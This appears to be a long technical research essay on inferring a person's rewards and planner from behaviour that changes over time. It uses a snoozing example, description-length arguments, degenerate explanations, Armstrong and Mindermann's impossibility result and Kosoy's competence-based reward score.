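That last drop comes from the proviso that no reward function may recur with a different policy. None of Anna's reward functions from the first five mornings can appear in the last five, which leaves only 186 of the 59,049 reward sequences. The proviso excludes nearly all of them because there are only three reward functions to choose from, whereas it would exclude almost none if rewards could be any real number. So under a fixed planner, how much the observer can learn from a visible change depends on how finely the observer distinguishes rewards.

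The count grows faster still if Anna's planner takes the whole list of past, present and future reward functions as its input. There are r^T such lists and N^T possible sequences of policies, so the number of compatible explanations is

r^T · N^(T(r^T − 1))

For ten mornings, this number has about 178,000 digits. Yet one in 1,024 explanations still fits what Anna did, and those that fit still contain 59,049 reward sequences. Almost all of the increase comes from the different possibilities for what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

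### Why the logarithm matters more than the count

Someone who asked Anna yes-or-no questions and got true answers would need about 4 questions to identify one explanation out of 12. With 62 billion explanations, they would need 36, which is only nine times as many questions for a set five billion times larger. The number of questions is the base-2 logarithm of the number of explanations, rounded up. The unrounded logarithm is the missing information in *bits*.

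If the pair can change freely every morning, each morning multiplies the number of possible explanations by 12 and adds log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits to the information the observer lacks. The total is 35.8 bits after ten mornings and 358 after a hundred. The number of explanations grows exponentially, even though the observer knows no less about Anna's hundredth morning than about her first. If the pair can change only once, the missing information rises much more slowly, from 10.2 bits after ten mornings to 13.7 after a hundred, and the average per morning falls towards zero. If the pair never changes, the total stays at 3.58 bits.

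Taking logarithms also makes it easier to separate the observer's ignorance about Anna's rewards from the observer's ignorance about her planner. Of the 3.58 bits missing each morning, 1.58 are about what Anna wants, and the other 2 are about what her planner would do with the two reward functions she doesn't have. With ten reward functions instead of three, 9 of the 12.3 missing bits would be about what her planner would do with the nine she doesn't have.

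A case with more possible explanations can therefore leave less uncertainty about the rewards. Allowing only the planner to change gives about 50 times as many explanations as allowing only the reward function to change. But when only the planner changes, Anna keeps the same one of three reward functions throughout, so the observer lacks 1.58 bits of information about what she wants, compared with almost 16 bits when only the reward function changes.

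The logarithm of the number of explanations equals the missing information only when all the explanations are equally likely. Otherwise it is an upper limit, because an observer with good reason to favour a few explanations needs fewer yes-or-no questions, on average, to identify the right one.

Giving every explanation equal weight amounts to a strong belief that change is frequent. Of the 62 billion sequences that fit ten mornings of snoozing, only 12 contain no change. In the average sequence, the pair changes on 8.25 of the nine nights. An observer who weighted the sequences equally would be almost certain that Anna's wants or planner kept changing, even though she did the same thing every morning.

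With equal weights, that observer learns nothing about Anna's rewards, as in the static case. Each reward sequence has a probability of 1 in 59,049 both before and after the ten mornings. Assuming a fixed planner changes this slightly. Four planners fit Anna's behaviour if she wanted the same thing every morning, but only the indifferent planner fits if she went through all three reward functions. Ten identical mornings therefore make each constant reward sequence 3.8 times as likely as before. Her unchanging behaviour is evidence of unchanging wants here only because the observer has already assumed that the planner does not change.

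### What a single record leaves open

With only one state, Anna's action shows her whole policy. Once days off return, there are two states and four possible policies. Each morning the observer sees her act in only one state, so two of the four policies fit what she does. If her policy can change every night, 2^10 = 1,024 policy sequences fit a ten-day record, but only one policy fits if it stays the same and the record includes both a workday and a day off.

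With n states and m actions, m^((n−1)T) sequences of deterministic policies are consistent with a record of T steps, because each step reveals the action in one state and leaves the actions in the other n − 1 states unknown. For a grid of 25 squares with five actions and 50 steps, the record leaves 5^1,200 of the 5^1,250 possible sequences. The observer needed 2,902 bits to identify the sequence before seeing the record and still needs 2,786 afterward.

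Each of these policy sequences has its own compatible sequences of planners and rewards. If Anna has two states and the observer considers three reward functions, there are 192 planner-reward pairs for each morning. Knowing her policy would reduce these to 48, while seeing one action reduces them only to 96, and every reward function remains possible in both cases.

If the person acts partly at random, a single record rules out even fewer explanations, and the observer needs repeated runs. Shehab and colleagues estimated the policy in their 5 × 5 grid experiments from as many as eight million runs of 50 steps each.

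### Real-valued rewards and a known planner

When rewards can be any real number, the observer has to count dimensions instead of explanations, where a dimension is a number that can vary freely without changing the behaviour. This count is informative only if the planner is restricted in some way, since otherwise every number in the reward sequence is free. Suppose the observer knows that the person is noisily rational and looks ahead, how much she discounts the future, and her action probabilities at every step.

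In the formula of Cao and colleagues, each choice of the values ν_t(s) then gives exactly one reward sequence that fits the observed policy. Shehab and colleagues restate this as a system of Tmn linear equations, one for each combination of step, state and action. The unknowns are the Tmn rewards and the Tn values. There are Tn more unknowns than equations, which leaves Tn free numbers, one for each state at each step.

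Counting what the observer can see gives the same total. In each state, the probabilities of the m actions add up to 1, so only m − 1 of them are independent. A policy sequence therefore supplies Tn(m − 1) independent numbers about Tmn unknown rewards. On the grid with 25 squares, five actions and 50 steps, the observer has 5,000 numbers to determine 6,250 rewards, which leaves 1,250 degrees of freedom. Watching for twice as long doubles all three figures, so the undetermined share stays at one fifth.

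How much these free numbers matter depends on what the observer wants to do with the rewards. In the example with one state and ten mornings, Anna has 20 rewards, 10 of them free. But changing a free number only shifts the rewards for snoozing and getting up on one morning by the same amount, so the observer still knows which she prefers that morning and by how much.

With more states, the free numbers can reverse the person's immediate preferences. But they shift the expected total reward of every policy by the same amount, by the potential-shaping result in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An assistant acting for her in the same environment over the same period can therefore use any of the reward sequences without extra regret. If the assistant doesn't know her planner, the regret bound rules out any such guarantee.

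Two explanations can fit the same behavior but make different predictions when the environment changes. Suppose Anna snoozes with probability 0.8, either because she prefers snoozing today or because she snoozes against her immediate preference so as to be rested tomorrow. If she buys a better mattress and wakes up rested whether or not she snoozes, the probability stays at 0.8 under the first explanation but falls to 0.2 under the second. This is why Cao and colleagues want the specific reward and not just one that imitates the agent. They cite the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules change when policy does.

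If the person never reaches a state, the observer learns nothing about any of its m rewards, whereas in a reached state only one number is missing. If the agent on the grid always starts in a corner and moves at most one square at a time, it needs eight moves to reach the opposite corner. Over the first eight steps, 100 combinations of square and step are out of reach. Each adds four free numbers, which raises the total from 1,250 to 1,650.

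Algorithms that report a single reward sequence have to choose one from this set. Setting all the free values to zero gives the *myopic* reward, which is the logarithm of the probability of each action. It describes a person who ignores future rewards when choosing, and it fits every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume people choose this way. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects a member of the set by least squares and works out how accurately an observer can estimate it from limited data. Both approaches give a single answer, but every other member of the set fits the behaviour equally well.

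### When the reward is known to be constant

If the reward function is the same at every step, the grid has only 125 unknown rewards instead of 6,250, but the observer still sees up to 5,000 independent numbers. Cao and colleagues proved that, under two conditions on the environment, these numbers determine such a reward function except for a constant added to every reward. The observer must also know the planner and any reward that comes after the last step.

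The proof uses the fact that a person with a deadline has less and less future to consider. At the last step, only immediate rewards matter. Her choices there determine the differences between the rewards for different actions in the same state, so only one number per state remains unknown to the observer. At earlier steps the same rewards apply, but she also considers where each action leads. Comparing her early choices with her choices at the last step therefore gives the observer information about those unknown numbers.

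An example from the paper has three states, A, B and C. From A, the person can go to B or C. From B she must go to A, and from C she must go to B. She starts in A and makes seven choices, counting the forced ones, without discounting the future. In an environment without chance, the logarithm of the probability of a path is its total reward minus an amount that is the same for all paths. The observer can therefore work out the difference in total reward between any two paths. Consider three of them:

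- A, B, A, C, B, A, B visits A three times, B three times and C once.
- A, C, B, A, C, B, A visits A three times, B twice and C twice.
- A, B, A, B, A, B, A visits A four times, B three times and never visits C.

The first two paths in the list differ by one visit to B in place of one to C, so comparing them gives the difference between the missing numbers for B and C. The path that never visits C makes one more visit to A and one fewer to C than the first path, which gives the difference between the numbers for A and C. All three missing numbers are then known up to a shared constant, and the rewards follow from them.

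The two conditions make such comparisons possible in general. *Full access* means that at some moment near the end, the person could be in any state. *Full action-rank* means that the time she spends in each state varies enough between plans of action for the resulting equations to have only one solution, apart from the shared constant. If the environment has full access but not full action-rank, the same behaviour fits several reward functions that don't change over time and that differ from each other by more than a constant.

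Anna's original mornings fail the test because the calendar determines how many workdays and days off she gets, whatever she does. An observer can learn how she compares snoozing with getting up on each kind of day, but not which kind of day she likes better.

Cao and colleagues show that d + 1 steps in a deterministic grid are enough to determine all but one of the numbers in a constant reward function, if the person can stay where she starts and can reach every state within d moves. From the corner of the 5 × 5 grid, d is 8, so nine steps determine 124 of the 125 numbers. If the reward may change at every step, the same nine steps leave at least 225 numbers free, and every further step adds 25.

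A few reward changes at known dates add much less ambiguity. Suppose the reward changes K times and each stretch between changes is long enough to meet the conditions. The observer can start with the last stretch and recover its reward function up to a constant. This also gives the value of each state at the start of that stretch, up to a constant, and those values serve as the final reward for the stretch before it. Working backwards leaves K + 1 free constants, one for each stretch, however long the stretches are. If the dates are unknown, the observer also has to find them. Shehab and colleagues do this by searching for the reward sequence with the fewest changes.

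## Why does a preference for simple explanations lead to degenerate ones?

Looking for the fewest changes of reward is a preference for simplicity. It helps Shehab and colleagues because they fix the planner first and search only over rewards. If the planner is also unknown, the explanation with the fewest changes has none. In that explanation, Anna always wanted the same thing, and her planner accounts for everything she did. Choosing the shortest description favours the same kind of answer. No published paper appears to extend Proposition 7, Armstrong and Mindermann's result that degenerate explanations are among the simplest, to people who change, though the proof needs only one addition to cover them.

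### One loop for any number of steps

Take any compatible sequence (p_1, R_1), …, (p_T, R_T), with rewards written to a fixed number of decimals so that a program can output them. Start from the shortest program that outputs it and add a loop that replaces each pair by p_t(R_t). The result is Anna's behaviour, π_1, …, π_T. A second loop turns the behaviour into a degenerate explanation, and there are three versions of it:

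- Replace each π_t by the greedy planner and a reward of 1 for whatever π_t prescribes.
- Replace each π_t by the zero reward and the indifferent planner for π_t.
- Do the same as in the first version, then reverse the signs of the planner and the reward.

Neither loop needs to specify T, because the end of the list determines when the loop stops. The description of the degenerate sequence is therefore at most a constant c longer than that of the original, however many mornings Anna has. Repeating 200 bits of instructions for each of 100 mornings would add 20,000 bits, but a loop contains them only once. The argument also holds for a planner P that takes the whole list of rewards, since a single application of P then replaces the first loop.

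We can start from any compatible sequence, including the shortest, so all three degenerate sequences are within c bits of the shortest explanation of Anna's behaviour, for every T. This follows from a general rule that computing something from an object adds at most the length of the program that does the computing to the description length. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists this rule among the basic properties of description length.

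### What an explanation adds to the behaviour

Another property on that list gives a more exact result. Write π for the whole sequence of policies, E for an explanation of it, and K for description length. Anyone who has E can compute π, so

K(E) = K(π) + K(E | π*), up to a constant

where π* is the shortest program for the behaviour and K(E | π*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs E when given π*. This last term is the explanation's *extra length*. It measures what the explanation contains beyond the behaviour. The first term is the same for every compatible explanation, so only the extra length can make one simpler than another. For the degenerate explanations it is at most a constant.

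*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) converts such lengths into probabilities. In the paper, a controller and the system it controls together produce an observed record, much as a planner and a reward function together produce a policy. The prior halves a pair's weight for each extra bit in its description. Given the record, a pair's probability is then 2 to the power of the record's description length minus the pair's, up to a constant factor. For Anna, the exponent is minus the extra length, so ten extra bits reduce an explanation's weight by a factor of 1,024.

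No algorithm can compute description lengths in general, but the comparisons here don't require computing them. They depend only on how much code must be added to one program to get another.

A preference for simplicity rules out many sequences, but the degenerate ones always remain. With two actions and three reward functions, 12^100 sequences, or about 2^358, fit a hundred mornings of snoozing. At most 2^200 of them can have an extra length of 200 bits or less, because there are no more programs than that.

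Simplicity also works well for prediction. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* reports a theorem by Ray Solomonoff about an observer who uses a simplicity prior to predict a sequence one binary digit at a time. If the digits come from any computable probability distribution μ, the observer's total expected squared error over all time is below about 0.35 × K(μ). An observer could therefore learn to forecast Anna's mornings even if her habits keep changing, provided they change according to some computable rule. But the forecasts don't help reveal what she wants, because a degenerate explanation can contain the same forecasting program and so predict the same mornings.

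### Changes that show in the behaviour

Suppose Anna snoozes on the first 37 of 100 workdays and gets up on the rest. The change could have come on any of 99 nights. *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times* (2015) describes the usual rule for coding such a date, which uses log₂ N bits for a whole number between 1 and N and treats all values as equally likely. With N = 99, the date takes 6.6 bits.

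Those 6.6 bits are part of the behaviour, so every explanation includes them. One explanation is that Anna is always greedy and her reward changed from snoozing to getting up after the 37th morning. Another is that she always wanted to get up, but her planner chose the lowest reward for 37 mornings and the highest afterwards. A program for either explanation can compute the date from the behaviour, without storing it again. Each explanation therefore adds only a constant length to the description of the behaviour, and a simplicity prior gives no general reason to say that her reward changed rather than her planner.

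The same holds for any amount of visible change. "Reward is whatever was done" combines a fixed greedy planner with rewards that follow her conduct. "Fixed reward, drifting planner" combines one unchanging reward function R with the indifferent planner for each day's policy. Their lengths are at most

K(π) + c and K(π) + K(R) + c

If R is zero everywhere, or gives 1 for getting up and 0 for snoozing, K(R) is a small constant and the two explanations are about equally simple. A more elaborate R takes more bits to describe. For example, four rewards chosen at random between −1 and 1 and written to three decimals take about 44 bits. These bits are counted only once, however often Anna's behaviour changes.

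These explanations require very different behavior from Anna's bedside assistant. If she is rewarded for doing whatever she does, the assistant should have helped her snooze until the 37th morning and helped her get up from then on. If she always wanted to get up, it should have woken her from the start.

A difference of a few bits can still change which explanation is more probable under the prior. If the greedy planner and its rewards take 12 more bits to write in a given language than the zero reward and its drifting planner, the zero-reward explanation is 4,096 times as probable. In a language with a built-in command for the greedy planner, the greedy explanation could be the more probable one.

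The myopic reward is another version of the explanation that the agent is rewarded for whatever it did. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls it a "trivial estimator". It is recomputed at each step, so it changes whenever the policy does.

When Anna's behaviour changes, we can see the date of the change, but we may not be able to tell which compatible pair she moved to. In the example with three reward functions, 12 pairs fit each policy. If she moves to a random one of them at each change, the true history contains another 3.6 bits per change that the degenerate explanations leave out.

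When the observer sees only Anna's actions, a simplicity prior does remove the advantage of a policy that changes every day to match them, but the observer still can't tell whether her policy stayed the same. Suppose she snoozes on about half of 1,000 workdays, in no pattern. A fixed policy of snoozing with probability one half has a short description but gives the record a probability of only 2^−1,000. A policy that changes to match each action gives the record a probability of 1 but takes about 1,000 bits to describe. The product of prior and likelihood is therefore the same for both policies, up to a constant factor.

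### Changes that do not show

Reversing the signs of both Anna's planner and her reward function does not change her behaviour. Suppose both are reversed on five nights out of 99. There are 71,523,144 ways to choose the nights, so specifying them takes about 26 bits. Coding the five dates separately would take 33 bits because it would also record their order, which doesn't matter.

The dates of the reversals can't be inferred from the behaviour, so they add to the extra length of the true history. For most sets of dates, they add about 26 bits, which makes the history's weight about 72 million times smaller than it would be without the reversals. Some sets have much shorter descriptions, such as "every twentieth night". But fewer than one set in a thousand can be described in 15 bits or less, because there are too few programs that short.

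An observer who knows something about the timing of hidden changes needs fewer bits to specify when they happened. A hundred workdays make 20 working weeks, with 19 weekends between them. If the changes happen only over weekends, choosing five of those 19 takes 13.5 bits.

The 26 bits also cover only the timing of the changes, which is enough if Anna alternates between one pair and its mirror image. If she can move to any of the other 11 compatible pairs at each change, specifying the pairs, including the first, adds 21 bits, for a total of 47.

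Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the signs of the planner and the reward function are reversed. After T mornings there are 2^T possible histories, all with the same behaviour. *Two heads are better than two tapes*, a paper on Turing machines, states the general fact that most strings are nearly incompressible even when some other string is given. Here the given string is the behaviour. At most 2^(T−10) of the histories can have an extra length of T − 10 bits or less, so the chance that the tosses produce one of them is at most 1 in 1,024.

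So after T mornings, the true history is almost certainly longer than each degenerate explanation by at least T − 10 − c bits. This disadvantage grows with every morning. If c were 200, it would be at least 790 bits after 1,000 mornings.

Some changes add very little to the length of the description. If the signs are reversed every second night, one short instruction produces the whole pattern for any T. More generally, if a program of length ℓ can produce Anna's planners and rewards at every step from the behaviour and the date, the extra length of the true history is at most ℓ plus a constant, however long she lives. For example, if her liking for coffee falls by one per cent every day, that rule has to be written only once.

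The rule must be computable, and the observer must have access to everything it depends on. If Anna's wants depend on the weather, the observer needs the weather record and can then use it in every explanation. If they depend on unmeasured hormone levels that fluctuate at random, the true history of her wants contains new information every day.

The table compares several hidden histories in which Anna switches between one pair and its mirror image. The figures leave out the fixed instructions, whose length doesn't depend on T.

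| Hidden reversals | Extra bits, 100 mornings | Extra bits, 1,000 mornings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Every second night | 0 | 0 |
| On five random nights | 26 | 43 |
| With probability 5% each night | 28 | 286 |
| Coin toss every morning | 100 | 1,000 |

We can prove that the prior favours the degenerate explanations only if the extra length of the true history exceeds c, so whether we can prove it depends on how fast that length grows. If c is 200, the extra length exceeds it after a little over 200 mornings with the coin tosses, about 700 with the nightly probability of 5%, and nearly three trillion with only five random reversals.

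Sign reversals make the arithmetic easy, but rewards can also change in more ordinary ways that behaviour doesn't reveal. Anna's wish to be on time may vary from day to day without ever becoming weak enough to change what she does. If its strength takes one of eight levels at random each morning, the exact history of her rewards contains 3 bits a day that can't be recovered from her behaviour.

But an assistant would lose little by ignoring those bits. An explanation in which Anna wants to be on time with a constant, average strength is much shorter than the exact history and leads to the same help. A preference for simple explanations therefore ranks the exact history below this summary as well as below the degenerate explanations. With the reversals, no such summary exists. Under the exact history, the assistant should wake her on some mornings and let her sleep on others, and any explanation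 that leaves out the dates gets some mornings wrong.

### The button agent in bits

Armstrong's button agent switches between B(0) and B(1) whenever an outsider presses X. Suppose it acts for 100 turns, and X is pressed in five of the 99 gaps between them. If the observer describes the agent by one policy per turn, that description includes the timing of the five presses, which takes about 26 bits to specify.

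All three readings of X need the same dates. If X overrides the agent, the agent has a fixed reward for B(0), and its planner alternates between picking the highest and the lowest reward. If X releases the agent, the fixed reward is for B(1), and the planner alternates in the opposite order. If X changes what the agent enjoys, the planner always picks the highest reward, and the rewards alternate. A short program can produce each of these histories from the behaviour, so none of them adds another 26 bits.

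Armstrong's single reward for the switched reading depends on the number of X presses, so it needs a rule about even and odd numbers but no dates. Neither the reward nor the planner ever changes, for an apparent saving of 26 bits. Once the state includes the number of X presses, though, the agent's policy contains no dates either, so the overridden and released readings each become one fixed planner. The overridden reading's planner picks the highest reward after an even number of presses and the lowest after an odd number.

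| Explanation | Dates in bits, one policy per turn | Dates in bits, X presses in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 26 | 0 |
| Released | 26 | 0 |
| Switched | 26 | 0 |
| Any of these, with five random hidden reversals | 52 | 26 |
| Any of these, with a coin toss every turn | 126 | 100 |

An observer who mixed the two columns might compare an X-dependent reward (0 bits) with a planner that changes on five listed dates (26 bits) and conclude, at odds of 72 million to one, that the agent's wants switched. Those odds would be misleading because they come entirely from describing the first explanation with X in the state and the second without it.

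That leaves the length of the rules. Suppose that picking the highest reward takes 10 bits, the rule about even and odd numbers takes 15, reversing a sign takes 3 and naming a button takes 1. The overridden reading then takes 10 + 15 + 3 + 1 = 29 bits. The switched reading takes 10 + 15 = 25, because its reward counts presses of the button whose number matches the rule. The 4-bit difference makes the switched reading 16 times as probable, but the overridden reading would be more probable in a language where the rule takes 5 more bits inside a reward than inside a planner.

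Armstrong notes that, in general, complexity can move between the planner and the reward function without making the pair more complex. The rule about X is part of the reward in the switched reading and part of the planner in the other two. A constant reward would also fit the behavior if the planner contained the whole policy, so description length doesn't explain why people find the three readings more natural than that one.

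### When the planner ignores the reward

The indifferent planner deserves a closer look because it makes the evidence about rewards disappear altogether. Suppose the observer believes that Anna has an indifferent planner at every step, without knowing which ones, and that these planners are independent of her rewards. By Bayes' rule,

P(R_1, …, R_T | π) = P(R_1, …, R_T) × P(π | R_1, …, R_T) / P(π)

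Because the planners ignore the rewards, the probability of π is the same for every reward sequence. The fraction is therefore 1, and the posterior equals the prior.

If that prior favours short descriptions, the most probable reward sequence is one that never changes. With three reward functions, a patternless sequence of 1,000 rewards takes about 1,585 bits to describe. A constant sequence needs only an instruction to repeat and less than 2 bits to choose the reward. So the observer's best single guess is that what Anna wanted never changed, even if she behaved differently every day.

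The observer may still be quite unsure whether Anna's wants changed. Suppose "repeat this reward" and "follow this list" each take 20 bits, and there are no other programs. Each arbitrary list is extremely improbable, but there are 3^1,000 of them, and together they are as probable as the three constant sequences, so the odds that her wants changed are about even. An observer who reports only the most probable sequence would hide this uncertainty.

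The posterior exactly equals the prior only if planners and rewards also have separate programs. If the observer instead measures the length of one program that outputs both, the two can share code. Once the planner contains Anna's behaviour, a reward of 1 for whatever she did adds little to the program's length, even though this planner ignores the reward. Her behaviour would then make that reward sequence more probable without being evidence that it is her actual reward.

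A milder form of the problem occurs in the training of language models, where people compare two answers and a program infers a reward from their choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing one answer over the other as

η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in reward the person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they pay, and η collects habits and other influences, such as the order of the answers. If β is zero, the person's choices may look random or follow a habit, but they contain no information about Δ. An indifferent planner corresponds to a β of zero at every step, with η accounting for everything Anna does.

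Xing proves that choices alone are not enough to tell reward, attention and habit apart, and that neither a prior nor more data fixes this. Even when attention, β, is known and positive, the number of choices needed to tell a reward difference of δ from one of −δ grows as 1/(β²δ²). A tenth of the attention therefore requires a hundred times as many choices, and no number of choices is enough when β is zero.

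### Failing to reject an explanation and preferring it

The loops prove that an observer who uses only description length can't reject the degenerate explanations. Each is at most c bits longer than the shortest explanation that fits, so even the best explanation is at most 2^c times as probable as a degenerate one. This holds for every person and every T.

For a person who doesn't change, the separate claim that the observer should prefer a degenerate explanation rests on the conjecture that sensible explanations are clearly more complex than the simplest ones (Conjecture 9). A reviewer of the version that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to NIPS 2018 objected that they had assumed without justification that the true pair is complex even when the policy is known. The reviewer added that the assumption becomes stronger as the constant in the proof grows, and asked for an upper limit on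 that constant. After reading Armstrong and Mindermann's reply, the reviewer found their explanation of the assumption convincing.

If hidden changes are random, as with a coin toss every morning, the extra length of the true history eventually exceeds any fixed c, so the observer doesn't need to assume an upper limit for the true history. But this holds only if such changes really happen, which nobody can check from behaviour.

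Without them, the conjecture is still needed, and time alone does not strengthen it. If Anna has one planner with elaborate biases, a program has to describe them only once, whether it covers one morning or a thousand. Any advantage the degenerate explanations have over the sensible one therefore stays about the same, and grows only if new details of her biases keep appearing that can't be worked out from what she does.

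Visible changes may even weaken the conjecture. Suppose Anna's planner takes 100,000 bits to describe, and her reward function changes every day and takes 2 bits to specify each time. A program for 1,000 days of her behaviour can then consist of the planner and the list of rewards, about 102,000 bits in total. If each day's policy took 5,000 bits to write out, listing the policies separately would take 5 million bits. The shortest program might well contain her real planner and real rewards, in which case the true explanation would be barely longer than the shortest one. A single policy gives much less reason to expect this, because the planner is used only once.

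This argument is not a proof. A shorter program might generate the same behaviour in some other way, and nobody has shown that a human brain divides into a planner and a reward function. Even if the argument is right, the true explanation is no simpler than the degenerate ones, or than the explanation that reverses both its planner and its reward function.

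## Would a different measure of simplicity help?

The degenerate explanations have short programs, so they count as simple when simplicity is measured by description length. An observer could use another programming language, penalize running time, or penalize the complexity of rewards and planners separately, but none of these changes reliably rules out the degenerate explanations. Scoring a reward by how well the person does on it does rule them out, but only by assuming that the person is competent.

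### Another programming language

If Anna never changes, the choice of language alone can determine whether an explanation or its mirror image is simpler. In a reasonable language, the two differ in length by at most c bits. If switching languages changes each description length by at most k bits, it changes the gap between them by at most 2k, so a modest k can be enough to make either one the shorter. A short command for Anna's weak-willed planner would shorten the explanation in which she wants to be on time, while a short command for the reversed planner would shorten the one in which she wants to be late. Whoever designs the language has to choose, and Armstrong and Mindermann call what makes a language reasonable a long-standing open problem.

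The choice of language matters less when the gap in length grows with time. If a coin toss decides the hidden sign reversals each morning and c is 200 bits, the true history is almost certainly at least T − 210 bits longer than each degenerate explanation after T mornings. If k is 500, it is at least T − 1,210 bits longer in the other language too, so the degenerate explanations are eventually shorter in both languages. A language in which the true history was still shorter after 10,000 mornings would need a k of at least 4,895. It would have to contain much of the list of reversals, which the observer is trying to find out.

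Some differences in complexity between readings never grow. For example, the three readings of Armstrong's button agent differ by a few bits however long the agent runs, so the choice of language always determines which one is simplest.

### Charging for running time

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that charge for running time as well as length. Let α_p and α_R be programs for the planner and the reward function, l the length of a program, and t the number of operations it takes to work out the policy from the two programs. Then

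Kt(p, R) = min [l(α_p) + l(α_R) + log t]

KT(p, R) = min [l(α_p) + l(α_R) + t]

where the minimum is over all programs for p and R.

Counting running time makes the greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever Anna does more complex, but how much more depends on the measure. To find the best action, this planner computes the reward for each action, and each time the reward program has to run Anna's whole policy to check whether she would take it. With m actions, the policy runs m times instead of once. Under Kt, this adds only log₂ m bits, which is 1 bit for Anna's two actions and 10 bits for 1,024 actions. Under KT, it can add much more. If one run of the policy takes a million operations, then with Anna's two actions the second run adds a million to the total.

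Proposition 10 of the paper states that the degenerate explanations survive both penalties. The indifferent planner with the zero reward is the easy case, because the planner never looks up the reward and takes no longer than the policy itself. The greedy planner case assumes that a planner can read the program that computes the reward. That program contains Anna's policy. Given a state and an action, it runs the policy and returns 1 if the policy prescribes that action and 0 otherwise. The planner first checks whether the reward program has this form. If it does, the planner extracts the policy, runs it once and outputs the result. Otherwise, the planner searches for the highest reward as usual. Its output always matches the ordinary greedy planner's, but it skips the slow search for this reward.

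The paper does not cover people who change, but the argument for the zero reward extends to T steps. For any compatible sequence, we can define a new planner at each step that ignores its input and runs the old planner on the old reward. The new planners perform the same operations as the old ones, so the running time does not grow, and one loop covers all the steps.

The greedy planner has to check for the wrapper, which takes, say, seven operations. If it receives a new reward program every morning, it has to check every morning. Each morning takes at least one operation anyway, so the checks increase the total time at most eightfold, which adds no more than 3 bits under Kt for any T. Under KT, the checks add 700 after a hundred mornings, so the difference no longer stays below a fixed c. If a single program supplies the rewards for the whole period, one check is enough and the difference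 stays fixed under both measures.

Neither charge helps the true history if its hidden changes are random, because the list of changes is as long as before.

### Separate charges for the reward and the planner

An observer could instead limit the complexity of only the reward or only the planner. This fails because one part of each degenerate pair is already about as simple as possible. A limit on the reward still allows the zero reward, and a limit on the planner still allows the greedy planner and its reverse.

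Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three. Armstrong and Mindermann call this ad hoc, and write that most such suggestions they have heard come from a desire to get around the theorem. The requirement would also still allow hybrids. For example, Anna might have no wants on workdays and simply snooze, while on days off she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does. Any simple rule for dividing the states can spread the complexity across the two halves in this way.

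When Anna changes over time, dividing her behaviour by day is such a rule. If each day's policy takes about as long to describe, putting the behaviour from three days in ten into the planner and the rest into the reward splits the description length roughly 30:70. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of either, so for every explanation that meets the requirement, the version with reversed signs meets it too.

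The observer could also penalize changes, adding a penalty of a for each change of reward and b for each change of planner, and choose the compatible sequence with the lowest total. If Anna's policy changes on V nights, her reward or her planner must change on each of those nights, so the total is at least V times the smaller of a and b.

Some compatible sequence always reaches that minimum, because changing only the reward or only the planner can account for any behaviour. Such a sequence therefore explains every visible change in behaviour by changing whichever of the two carries the lower penalty.

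For example, suppose Anna changes her habit three times, with a = 5 and b = 6. The simplest explanation is that her wants changed three times, which has a total complexity of 15. If a rises to 7 and her behaviour stays the same, the simplest explanation becomes that her planner changed three times, with a total complexity of 18.

More data can make the observer more confident without giving any better reason for the answer. Suppose a reward change adds one bit less to an explanation's complexity than a planner change does. After 20 visible changes, the explanation that attributes all of them to the reward is 2^20, or about a million, times as probable as the one that attributes them all to the planner. Both explanations are still unlikely. If the observer considers one explanation for each way of assigning the 20 changes, each change has a two-thirds chance of being a reward change, and the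 chance that all 20 are is about 0.03%.

Penalizing reward changes by their size doesn't help either, because a tiny change can be enough to make the greedy planner switch actions, so the total penalty stays close to zero.

### Scoring a reward by how well the person does on it

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, disputes the conclusion that behaviour alone cannot show what an agent wants. Kosoy is developing a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and calls a reward for whatever the agent did "contrived" because it takes about as long to describe as the behaviour. A better reward function would have a much shorter description, and the agent would still do unusually well on it. In one version of the proposal, a reward function U has the score

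score(U) = log₂(1/q) − K(U)

where K(U) is the description length of U, and q is the probability that a random policy earns at least as much as the agent's policy under U. The observer draws random policies from a simplicity prior, so policies with short programs are more likely. In the simplest case, the observer also knows what the agent believes about the world. Kosoy slightly prefers a version that replaces log₂(1/q) with the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well, and leaves open whether the two versions always agree to within a constant.

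Suppose Anna's full policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, her real reward function takes 50, and a random policy has a 2^−800 chance of doing as well as she does on that reward. The approximate scores are then as follows.

| Reward function | log₂(1/q) | Own length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her real reward | 800 | 50 | 750 |
| 1 for whatever she does | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 1 | −1 |
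| Her real reward, negated | 0 | 52 | −52 |

Under the reward that gives 1 for whatever Anna does, q is about 2^−1,000, because only policies that act as she does can match her. The reward's length cancels this out. Under the zero reward, every policy does equally well, so q is 1. Under the negated reward, almost every policy does at least as well as Anna's, so q is close to 1.

The simplicity prior on random policies is essential. If the observer tossed a coin for every action instead, only one policy in 2^100 would match Anna at snoozing a hundred mornings in a row, so snoozing would score very high. A stone would score just as high for lying still. Under the simplicity prior, "always snooze" is one of the most likely policies, so it scores almost zero. But this also prevents the score from identifying the wants behind very simple behaviour. No reward function scores far above zero for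 Anna's two-state morning policy or the button agent. Kosoy accepts this, noting that there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock.

The score uses a fairly weak assumption of competence instead of a planner. Suppose Anna wants to be on time but lacks willpower. If the observer sees only that she snoozes on workdays, most random policies are at least as good as hers at being on time, and her real reward gets a negative score. If the observer also sees her set three alarms, lay out her clothes the night before and pay for taxis, the same reward may get the highest score even though she still snoozes, because few random policies do all that. The observer doesn't need a model of her mistakes, as long as she does better overall than nearly all random policies.

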